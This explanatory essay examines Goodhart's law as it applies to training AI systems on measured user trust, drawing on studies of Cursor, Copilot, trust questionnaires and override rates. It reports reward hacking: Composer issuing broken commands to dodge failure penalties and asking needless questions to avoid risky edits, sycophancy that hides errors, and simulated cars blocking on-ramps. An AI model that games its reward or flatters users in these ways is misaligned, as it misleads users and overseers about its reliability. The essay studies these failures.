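# Goodhart's law and user trust as an optimization target for AI

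## What is the argument against optimizing AI for user trust?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize the measure itself. Companies that want people to trust their AI systems can record signs of trust, such as ratings, questionnaire answers or how often users follow a system's advice, and train the system to produce more of them. The argument against this is that these signs only stand in for trust the system deserves, so the training pushes the system toward whatever increases them, which may include flattery, persuasion and hiding errors.

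One widely used product comes close to the pure case. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI model called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company trains the model on these responses by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model so that behavior followed by a high score becomes more frequent. In their simplified illustration an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

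0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. A model that maximizes this score shows a suggestion when acceptance is likelier than that, and otherwise shows nothing. (The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size.) Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is no shortage of data. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

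The formula does not measure whether the code is correct. Correct code scores higher only to the extent that programmers accept it more often than faulty code. Presumably they usually do, and Cursor's users may well have got a better product.

The suggestion a user is most likely to accept is not always the most useful one. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used two weeks of logs from 535 Microsoft programmers to train a model to predict which suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot a programmer would accept. They then took 164 programming problems with known correct solutions and had the model rank every opening stretch of each solution, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the whole. Every candidate was correct as far as it went, but the complete solution was the one worth showing. When the prompt already contained at least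 one line of code, the top-ranked candidate for over 60 of the problems fell within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single token. This is probably because a first line is more often right than a whole function, so programmers are more likely to accept it. The model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot displayed, which may have been short, and the bias toward short suggestions did not appear when the prompt contained only a description of the task. Even so, Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and say that it applies to acceptance rate.

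### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. Critics later used the remark against the Thatcher government, which tried to run monetary policy by setting targets for the money supply. The wording most people now quote came from outside economics. In a 1996 chapter on accountability, Keith Hoskin attached Goodhart's name to the claim that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audit in British universities, rephrased it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A similar idea, Campbell's law, says that social indicators are more likely to be corrupted once decisions depend on them, and versions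 of it date back to 1969.

Goodhart's wording is more careful than Strathern's, which presents the tendency he described as a fact. Writers on AI safety usually describe the problem using the idea of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal too hard to measure. Bloom and Nesov's *Goodhart's Law* lists four ways a proxy can fail under optimization. It illustrates the general idea with the story of a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and so made many tiny ones, a failure fairly similar to the one-token code suggestion.

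*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the argument's logical core, which is that a positive correlation between a proxy M and a target V across the outcomes observed so far does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. The correlation describes a given set of outcomes, but a new policy changes which outcomes occur.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

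Applying this to trust requires separating it from reliance, though everyday speech treats the two as the same. The standard definition of trust comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the user's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's output or letting the system act. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, and workload or low self-confidence can also change what people do. A physician who accepts a diagnostic program's predictions at the end of a long shift is relying on it but may not trust it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) criticizes earlier game-theoretic models of AI governance for treating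 trust and the decision to adopt a system as the same thing.

A system's reliability is how often it does the relevant task correctly. Its trustworthiness is broader and covers whatever makes trusting it sensible, including reliability and, where they matter, honesty and regard for the user's interests. People can overestimate or underestimate both. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers, putting the controllers' benefits at risk.

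*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines warranted trust in causal terms. It calls a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", an explicit or implicit expectation such as accurate predictions or equal treatment of loan applicants, if the model is capable of meeting it. Trust is warranted when this trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by making the model worse and seeing whether the user's trust falls. If it does not, the trust depended on something other than the model's quality.

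Their example is a polished interface, which tends to accompany a good model because developers with large budgets tend to produce both. But a user who trusts a system because of its interface will keep trusting it even if someone degrades the model. By this definition, even an excellent system can attract unwarranted trust, which does the user no harm as long as the system stays excellent. (Philosophers often use "warranted" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it, in different senses, to justified, well-grounded and merely plausible trust.) It is not enough for the system's quality to affect the user's trust, because that trust may still be far too high. Warranted trust must also fit the system's actual trustworthiness, a match that Lee and See call calibration.

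Jacovi and colleagues point out that the level of trust alone doesn't show whether the trust is warranted. A high score on a trust questionnaire can reflect warranted or unwarranted trust.

Discussing public institutions in the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejected the common call for more trust: "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." People who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. O'Neill's aim is more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. Institutions should therefore be competent, honest and reliable, and give people usable evidence that they are. They cannot produce trust themselves, because other people give it. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, argues that the same is true of AI agents, since users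 grant trust and builders can only offer them justification for relying on the system.

O'Neill's point is about what to want, and it would hold even if pursuing trust for its own sake harmed nothing else. The Goodhart argument adds the causal claim that pursuing trust tends to make a system less worthy of the trust it gains, or at least to open a gap between how much users trust the system and how trustworthy it is.

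### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Measured trust can rise without a rise in warranted trust.
2. The process that optimizes measured trust can find the ways in which this happens.
3. At the margin, these ways are cheaper than making the system more reliable.
4. Users' corrections come too late, or too weakly, to remove the advantage.

Therefore, optimizing measured trust puts a system under continuing pressure to gain trust that it has not earned.

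Premise 1 is the easiest to support. "Measured trust" here covers any recorded quantity that stands for trust, including reliance rates and override rates (the share of a system's recommendations that users reject or reverse). Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Copilot data provide a clearer example. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that hiding the 52.9% of suggestions that programmers were least likely to accept would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, a figure they expect to be too high. The model that writes the code would have been no better. Such a filter might help programmers by saving them time on bad suggestions, so a gap between the measure and the model's ability need not hurt anyone, and the premise requires only that the gap exists.

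In premise 2, the optimizer may be a training algorithm, a product team that ships whichever version scores best with users, or an agent that plans its actions with its user's trust in mind. None of these needs a theory of human psychology. Training, for example, tries variations and keeps what scores well. What it can find depends on what the system can do. A system that converses freely has many more ways to charm users than a code completer does, so the premise becomes more plausible as systems become capable of more kinds of behavior.

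The third premise compares ways of raising measured trust at the margin. Suppose one more unit of effort raises measured trust by *a* if it goes into reliability and by *b* if it goes into anything else that moves the measure, such as tone, confidence or the choice of what to leave out. The optimizer favors the second use whenever *b* is greater than *a*. For a system that makes frequent and obvious mistakes, *a* is probably large, and optimizing for trust will improve the system. The balance can shift later because further gains in reliability become harder to achieve and harder for users to see. If users cannot check an answer, they cannot reward it for being right, which drives *a* toward zero however valuable the improvement is. Because *b* may not exceed *a* in a given product, this premise depends on evidence more than the others do.

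Corrections would normally close the gap. A user who discovers that a confident answer was wrong trusts the system less, which lowers the measure. Premise 4 holds only if this feedback is slow or weak. It is slow when users rate a conversation as it ends but the consequences come months later. Feedback is also weak when answers are hard to check, and checking falls largely to users, as Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) complain in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The behavior that raises trust may also weaken the correction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that control over an assistant requires both the power to override it and the ability to notice when to do so. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, can suppress the signal that would have prompted a correction. In the game-theoretic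 model of *Trust or Check?*, where developers adapt to users' behavior, users must withhold some trust to avoid being exposed to risk.

The argument concludes that the pressure exists, but other forces on a system, such as accuracy tests before release, may outweigh it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against inferring that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always lowers performance on the target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes statistical conditions under which optimizing a proxy stays useful. If all four premises hold, the pressure lasts as long as the optimization does, but if only the first three hold and users catch up quickly, it is real but short-lived.

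The argument does not require anyone to intend deception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its agent for longer coding tasks, on the responses of live users. The training process at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer could avoid the penalty for failing a task by issuing a broken command, and it learned to do so on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it incurred no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor removed both unwanted habits. The post describes the broken commands as deliberate, but selection by score is enough to explain them. Both cases show a system learning to protect its score in a way its makers had not foreseen, which is all that premise 2 requires, though neither shows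 users being misled into trust.

### Two replies

One reply is that users' trust follows reliability well enough, and that although a glossy interface can fool some people for a while, the effect is not large. This disputes premise 1 in practice, and premise 3 with it. If people notice failures and trust the system less because of them, charm helps little and the easiest way to gain trust is to be right. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues offer a version of this argument. They argue that real users with work to do are less forgiving than a benchmark, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, optimizing it must produce a better model. That conditional is hard to dispute, but there is disagreement over whether a reward built from users' reactions ever captures what they want.

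The other reply accepts that users can be fooled today and denies premise 4. Its proponents want the system to pursue trust over years instead of approval at the end of a session. A lie that users discover then loses the system all the trust that would have followed, so honesty becomes the better policy. O'Neill made the same point about institutions in passing, saying they have to be trustworthy because "you can't fool all of the people all of the time", before adding "Usually." If a deception gains g in trust now, and users discover it with probability q, the system loses L in future trust when they do. The deception lowers expected trust overall when qL is greater than g. A longer horizon raises L but does much less to raise q. Where users have no way of finding out, q is close to zero, and a longer horizon gives the system no reason to be honest.

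## How is trust measured, and what can raise each measure without raising reliability?

Trust is an attitude, so a developer who wants to raise it must first choose something to record. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 30 measures in research on automated systems, including questionnaires, heart rate and the time people take to respond to an alarm. The argument's first premise is that measures like these can rise without a rise in warranted trust. Almost any measure will occasionally do this, but the premise matters more if it happens easily and if a developer or a training process can cause it.

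### Questionnaires

One of the shortest questionnaires comes from Bonnie Muir's research on automated factory equipment. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) used it with people who watched videos of a robot arm clearing a table and could step in before it picked up an object. After each move, participants rated how predictable the robot's behavior was, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations in the future, and how much they trusted it overall. The trust score was the average of the four answers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

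If people take the first item literally, its score can rise without any gain in ability, since a robot that drops the wine glass every time is perfectly predictable. People probably don't answer so literally, because Kohn and colleagues report that on a similar scale, answers about predictability moved together with answers about trust. None of the four items concerns honesty, which is a more serious limit. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose, which is reasonable for a robot arm but less so for a chatbot.

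AI researchers most often measure trust with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust ("The system is reliable") and five express distrust ("The system is deceptive"). Researchers usually reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12, which assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested this assumption in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024) with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. A single score fitted the answers poorly, but separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. Someone can be confident in an assistant's abilities and still be wary of it. A developer could therefore raise the average by making users less wary, perhaps by removing warnings, without making them more confident.

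The scale does respond to quality when people know about it. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, asked people to imagine using an AI assistant that had already helped them choose a phone plan. The average score was 5.03 if the earlier plan had worked out well and 3.38 if it had poor reception and too little data. In a second experiment, the average was 2.83 for an assistant that had put sponsored plans at the top of its list without saying so, and 5.09 for one that ranked plans on quality. Participants learned about the sponsorship from the story, though, and a real customer who never found out would have had no such reason to give a lower score.

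One of the 12 statements is "I am familiar with the system." People become familiar with even a bad system by using it, and raising this answer from 1 to 7 adds half a point to the average. McGrath and colleagues found that this statement had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale and left it out of a three-item version they developed for repeated use. The short version also omits every statement about deception or integrity, because these predicted the total score and people's intentions to use the system less well. It still detected the effect of the hidden sponsorship, but again among people who had just read about it.

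Ease of use may also raise trust scores. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people who found an automated adviser more usable also reported trusting it much more. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, but it is consistent with the worry that polished interfaces raise trust. Developers can also raise scores by changing the questions. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers use custom scales, often with a single item, more than any established scale. A company that writes its own survey can keep the questions on which it scores well.

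The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Ullman and Malle designed for robots, comes closest to covering trustworthiness as a whole. Its 16 items separate trust in a system's performance from moral trust, such as belief in its sincerity. Respondents may skip items they think do not apply. This is sensible for a robot vacuum cleaner, but users who have no idea whether a chatbot is sincere can also skip the sincerity items, and the average then depends on their answers about performance.

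Different questionnaires do not necessarily agree. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compared the trust ratings people gave during a task with their scores on Ullman and Malle's measure afterwards. The correlation was 0.40 for people working with a robot. For people working with an AI, it was −0.11, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer who is allowed to pick between two such measures therefore has some control over the result.

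### Ratings and repeat use

A thumbs-up button or star rating records whether a user liked an answer enough to click. Treating this as a measure of trust assumes that users can judge an answer on the spot and that those who click resemble those who don't. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test can tell whether the explanation is clear and friendly, but usually not whether it is correct. Users may therefore mistake fluency for knowledge and length for thoroughness, and may prefer agreement with their own opinion to a correction. They may also click just to say thanks. Developers choose when to ask for a rating, so they can raise the average by asking after tasks that tend to go well.

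Repeat use is harder to fake, and it is some evidence of reliability where failures are obvious, as with a navigation app that keeps sending drivers down closed roads. But counting returning users as trusting ones assumes that people avoid systems they distrust, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on such systems anyway. An employer may require it, or there may be no alternative. Habit and the trouble of moving years of saved work elsewhere can also keep people coming back.

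People may also rely on an AI because the alternative is unpleasant. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more, because they faced social barriers to asking a person. If their teachers became less approachable, the students would probably use the AI more, even if neither the AI nor anyone's opinion of it changed.

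### Reliance and acceptance rates

The simplest reliance rate is the share of a system's recommendations that match what the user finally does. It includes every case in which the user would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

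of cases even if the doctor never looks at the program's answer. A stricter method, which some researchers use, is to have people answer first, then show them the recommendation and count how often those who disagreed with it switch. Few products could do this, because it makes the user do the work that the product is supposed to save.

Even switching has causes other than trust. Besides workload, Kohn and colleagues point to risk, since people rely more on themselves when the stakes are high. Checking a recommendation also takes effort, which some experiments imitate by making participants wait 30 seconds each time they verify one. A product that hides its sources behind several clicks also makes checking harder, and its acceptance rate may rise as a result.

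*Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that when a task becomes harder, people may rely more on automation because they doubt themselves, even though the automation is also making more mistakes. They may do this even when they would judge better alone, which the researchers Wickens and Dixon compare to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". However, obvious errors can also lead people to rely on it less.

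### How well reported trust predicts reliance

People's reported trust in automation is only weakly related to how much they rely on it, so each is a poor check on the other. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected 25 correlations between the two from earlier experiments, in which people turned automation on, let it run or followed its advice. The average was 0.15, which means reported trust accounted for about 2% (0.15 squared) of the differences in reliance between people. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a study of six people, which also produced a correlation of −0.16.

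*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a much stronger link, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between users' trust and how often they switched to an AI's advice. The method of calculation probably explains most of the difference. *Adjust for Trust* pooled all users' interactions, sorted them by the trust level the user had last reported, and compared the average switching rate at each level. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individuals, so higher trust can go with more switching on average even if one person's trust score is a poor predictor of what that person will do.

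McGrath and colleagues also found a strong link, with trust scores and a few other variables explaining at least 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. But participants reported these intentions in the same survey as their trust, and the situation was imaginary, so they didn't have to act on them.

These comparisons don't show whether trust and reliance change together when a system gets better or worse. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to decide whether an image contained more blue or orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw an automated recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the recommendations improved from 50% to 100% correct for half the participants and deteriorated from 100% to 50% for the other half. Every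 ten trials, participants rated how much they could trust the system.

Reported trust stayed flat in both groups. Participants who disagreed with the recommendation became more likely to switch to it as it improved, and less likely as it deteriorated. These trends were weak, and only the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge how well they were doing.

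The evidence is mixed. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of experiments that varied reliability, found that better automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. Together, the results support a limited version of the premise. Reported trust and reliance are so loosely connected that a change in one is poor evidence of a change in the other, so a company cannot confirm that users trust its product more by showing they use it more. But a weak correlation does not prove that either measure is easy to manipulate, and some of the weakness comes from small samples and crude questionnaires.

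### Override and approval rates in practice

Treating a low override rate as a sign of trust assumes that users would object if they saw a problem. Treating it as a sign of reliability also assumes that they would notice the problem.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them could be correct. The same users do object elsewhere, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

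Anthropic tested how carefully people read the requests by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The danger was as clear late in a session as early on, so the rise in approvals looks like habit or fatigue. These testers were not working on their own projects and may have been more careless than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the numbers to promote an automatic checker that replaces most of the requests. Even if ordinary users are several times more careful, an approval rate of 97% would be weak evidence that the approved commands were safe.

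The rate also excludes actions the agent takes without asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Some of these users trust the agent, and others are presumably tired of approving requests.

An earlier Anthropic study found that people let the agent do more without approval as they gained experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* attributes the change to trust, but adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have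 moved from approving each step to watching for problems, and an approval rate does not measure that kind of supervision.

Hospitals have the opposite problem, because doctors override many of the alerts their software produces. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90% and that false alarms can make overriding a habit. But a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that the advice is bad or that doctors ignore it.

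Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. The alert appeared when they opened the patient's record, before they could do any of these things. Yet 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts received care in line with the recommendations, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not see them. Doctors apparently took the advice later, outside the alert, so the override rate did not reflect it.

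Acceptance was a misleading measure of trust in this trial too. The recommended orders were already ticked when the alert opened, and in four cases a doctor seems to have signed one by mistake. One patient wrote to ask about a drug on their medication list that they had never taken.

Override rates also depend on which doctors receive the alerts and which patients the alerts concern. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% of the rest. Earlier use without trouble may have reassured the doctors. A hospital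 could lower its override rate considerably by sending the same warnings to a different mix of departments.

### Why a lower override rate can mean more errors

An override rate can be badly misleading. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 recommendations, and that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it while overriding a right one introduces an error.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
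| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 200 |
| Recommendations users override | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Of these, wrong | 80 | 15 |
| Of these, right | 20 | 5 |
| Errors left at the end | 100 − 80 + 20 = 40 | 200 − 15 + 5 = 190 |

System B has a fifth of System A's override rate but almost five times as many final errors. If E is the number of wrong recommendations, C is the number of those that users override, and S is the number of right recommendations they override, the final number of errors is E − C + S. The override rate is (C + S)/1,000, which omits E and counts correct and mistaken overrides equally.

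Reviewing the overrides would do little to distinguish A from B, because 80% of A's and 75% of B's are justified. Users miss 20 of A's 100 errors and 185 of B's 200, so an auditor who checked 100 randomly chosen accepted recommendations from each system would expect to find about 2 errors for A and 19 for B. The auditor would need some way to establish the right answer, which is often the expensive part. Where users can spot mistakes easily and override them with one click, few errors will get past them, so a low override rate is reasonable evidence that the system is reliable.

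If the developer of System A tried to reduce overrides by adding so many forms and confirmation screens that users gave up on overriding, the override rate would fall from 10% to zero. The recommendations would be as good as before, but the number of final errors would rise from 40 to 100.

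## When does pushing up an imperfect measure damage what it stands for?

An imperfect measure can still be a reasonable target. A company that keeps the best-rated of ten assistants will probably get a better one than if it picked at random, even if the ratings are rough. Whether optimizing measured trust does damage depends on why measured trust differs from warranted trust and on what the optimizer can change, which premises 2 and 3 address.

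### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can destroy the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise, so it affects every inexact measure. A company that tests fifty versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest trust score will tend to pick a version that was both good and lucky, so that version's later scores will probably be lower.

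*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization moves into a range where the usual relationship between a measure and what it stands for no longer holds. Among diagnostic programs whose advice doctors override 10% to 40% of the time, a lower rate may well mean better advice, but a rate near zero may mean that doctors have stopped reading it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

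*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure, or something connected to it, in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Reliability normally affects trust through the errors that users see. A developer who hides error messages raises trust without improving reliability, and trust becomes a worse guide to reliability.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a hospital announces that it will buy the program with the lowest override rate, vendors can compete by making their programs tedious to override. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this the cobra effect, after the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

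The four kinds of failure often occur together, and training a chatbot on trust scores can have the same effect as a vendor gaming them, even if no one intends it. But a failure of one of these kinds doesn't necessarily harm the goal itself. For example, a chatbot that owes part of its high trust score to luck is still likely to be a good one.

### Why noise usually disappoints without doing harm

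Suppose measured trust M is the sum of warranted trust W and noise N, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected warranted trust of a system that scores m is then

m × Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(N)) = m/2.

A system scoring 3 has an expected warranted trust of 1.5. Anyone who took the score at face value will be disappointed, but that is still well above the average of 0, and a system scoring 4 would have an even higher expected warranted trust. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest score remains the best strategy in cases like this.

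This can fail if some scores are much noisier than others. In Arbital's example, someone chooses among ten actions by their estimated value. Five are really worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are really worth −$20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about 90% of the time. Likewise, a new app with eight ratings can easily top a list of established apps with thousands. Discounting uncertain scores fixes this, but requires knowing how uncertain they are.

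The effect of optimization also depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are very rare, with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are more common. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is not, almost every extremely high score comes from an extreme error, and the expected value of the goal falls back to its average, which is no worse than not optimizing at all.

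Developers who train language models on human ratings usually penalize a model for drifting from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed reward errors, where extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly so. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while hardly drifting, by very occasionally producing an output whose reward is far too high. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models (models trained to predict people's preferences) and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails.

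Kwa and colleagues show that a bounded reward prevents this problem, so a trust questionnaire that stops at 7 can't have it. But a bounded score can still mislead if its error depends on the goal. Suppose ratings are exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones, and the noise averages zero at every level of quality but varies more widely than quality does. The highest scores will then go almost entirely to middling answers. Kwa and colleagues think errors and goals are probably not independent in practice. The main danger is that whatever raises the error also lowers the goal.

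### When persuasion competes with reliability

Suppose an agent, which could be a model in training or the team building it, has one unit of effort to spend. It puts a share r into reliability and the remaining 1 − r into persuasion, meaning anything that raises measured trust without making the system more reliable. Measured trust is

T = a√r + b√(1 − r),

where a and b are the strengths of the two effects. The square roots represent diminishing returns. At the best split, moving a little effort from one use to the other gains nothing, so the marginal returns are equal:

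a/(2√r) = b/(2√(1 − r)).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives r = a²/(a² + b²). (Premise 3 used a and b for the marginal returns themselves.) If reliability is proportional to √r, the results compare with those of putting all the effort into reliability as follows.

| Strength of persuasion | Best share for reliability (r) | Change in reliability | Change in measured trust |
|---|---|---|---|
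| b = a/2 | 0.8 | −11% | +12% |
| b = a | 0.5 | −29% | +41% |
| b = 2a | 0.2 | −55% | +124% |

Whether optimizing T does damage depends on where the agent starts. If a team had put all its effort into reliability, optimizing T would make its product worse. But if the team had been spending 90% of its effort on polish and a equals b, optimizing T would raise r from 0.1 to 0.5 and make the product better.

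The result also depends on the square root curve being infinitely steep at zero, which makes some persuasion worth the effort however small b is. With a curve that starts less steeply, a weak form of persuasion might not be worth any effort.

If total effort isn't fixed, persuasion need not reduce reliability. Let x be the effort put into reliability and y the effort put into persuasion, with each unit of effort lowering the agent's payoff by c. The agent now maximizes a√x + b√y − c(x + y), and the best x is a²/(4c²), which doesn't depend on b. More effective persuasion therefore raises measured trust without changing reliability. Users may still be worse off, because they will trust the system more than it deserves. If each extra unit of effort lowers the payoff by more than the last, effort put into persuasion makes further work on reliability less worthwhile. The agent then does less of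 that work, but the reduction is smaller than when total effort is fixed.

Economists call this a multitask problem. In its main case, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who cares only about total effort, not how it is divided, so paying more for one task draws attention away from the others. For example, critics of bonuses for test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach what the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of performance exist, and that the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. This implies that AI companies should reward trust less when accuracy is harder to measure, though that is also when they are most tempted to use trust as a substitute.

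Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company could similarly use user ratings to improve the layout of answers and experts to judge their content, though layout and content are hard to separate in a conversation.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They argue that an agent with a fixed budget, evaluated on only some aspects of quality, will underinvest in the rest. They explain sycophancy in a similar way. People who rate answers struggle to tell "correct but uncomfortable" ones from "incorrect but pleasing" ones, so the reward gives too much weight to satisfaction.

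Their benchmark is the ideal allocation of effort, and a system can fall short of it while still improving. It is also unclear how well an effort budget describes a chatbot, since flattery takes only a few words. But a chatbot can face a conflict even with no limit on effort, because one answer cannot both admit a mistake and hide it.

### Reward hacking

Computer scientists call such conflicts reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it by comparison with a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. The proxy measure must correlate positively with the true goal across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. This definition excludes policies that improve only slightly on the base policy and policies that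 optimize a measure nobody would have thought reasonable.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The score for commute times became about 25 times worse.

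When help desk staff behave as usual, satisfied callers are mostly people whose problems were solved. An AI system trained on satisfaction might learn to please callers faster by promising refunds, whether or not the company will pay them. The staff almost never did this, so the old correlation between satisfaction and solved problems is not evidence that these callers' problems were solved.

Correlation does give some protection to a policy that stays close to the original behavior. Let ρ be the correlation, P the gain on the proxy and G the gain on the goal, both in standard deviations under the base policy. Let D measure how far the new behavior departs from the old (Laidlaw and colleagues use a statistic called the χ² divergence). They prove that

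G ≥ (P − √((1 − ρ²)D)) / ρ.

If ρ is 0.6 and D is 1, the square root is 0.8. A gain of 0.9 on the proxy guarantees a gain of at least 0.17 on the goal, but a gain of 0.7 doesn't guarantee any improvement. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the base policy, training on the same flawed proxies improved on that policy in all five of their environments. These results use the penalty strength that did best on the true goal, which a developer normally couldn't observe. However, the better methods worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

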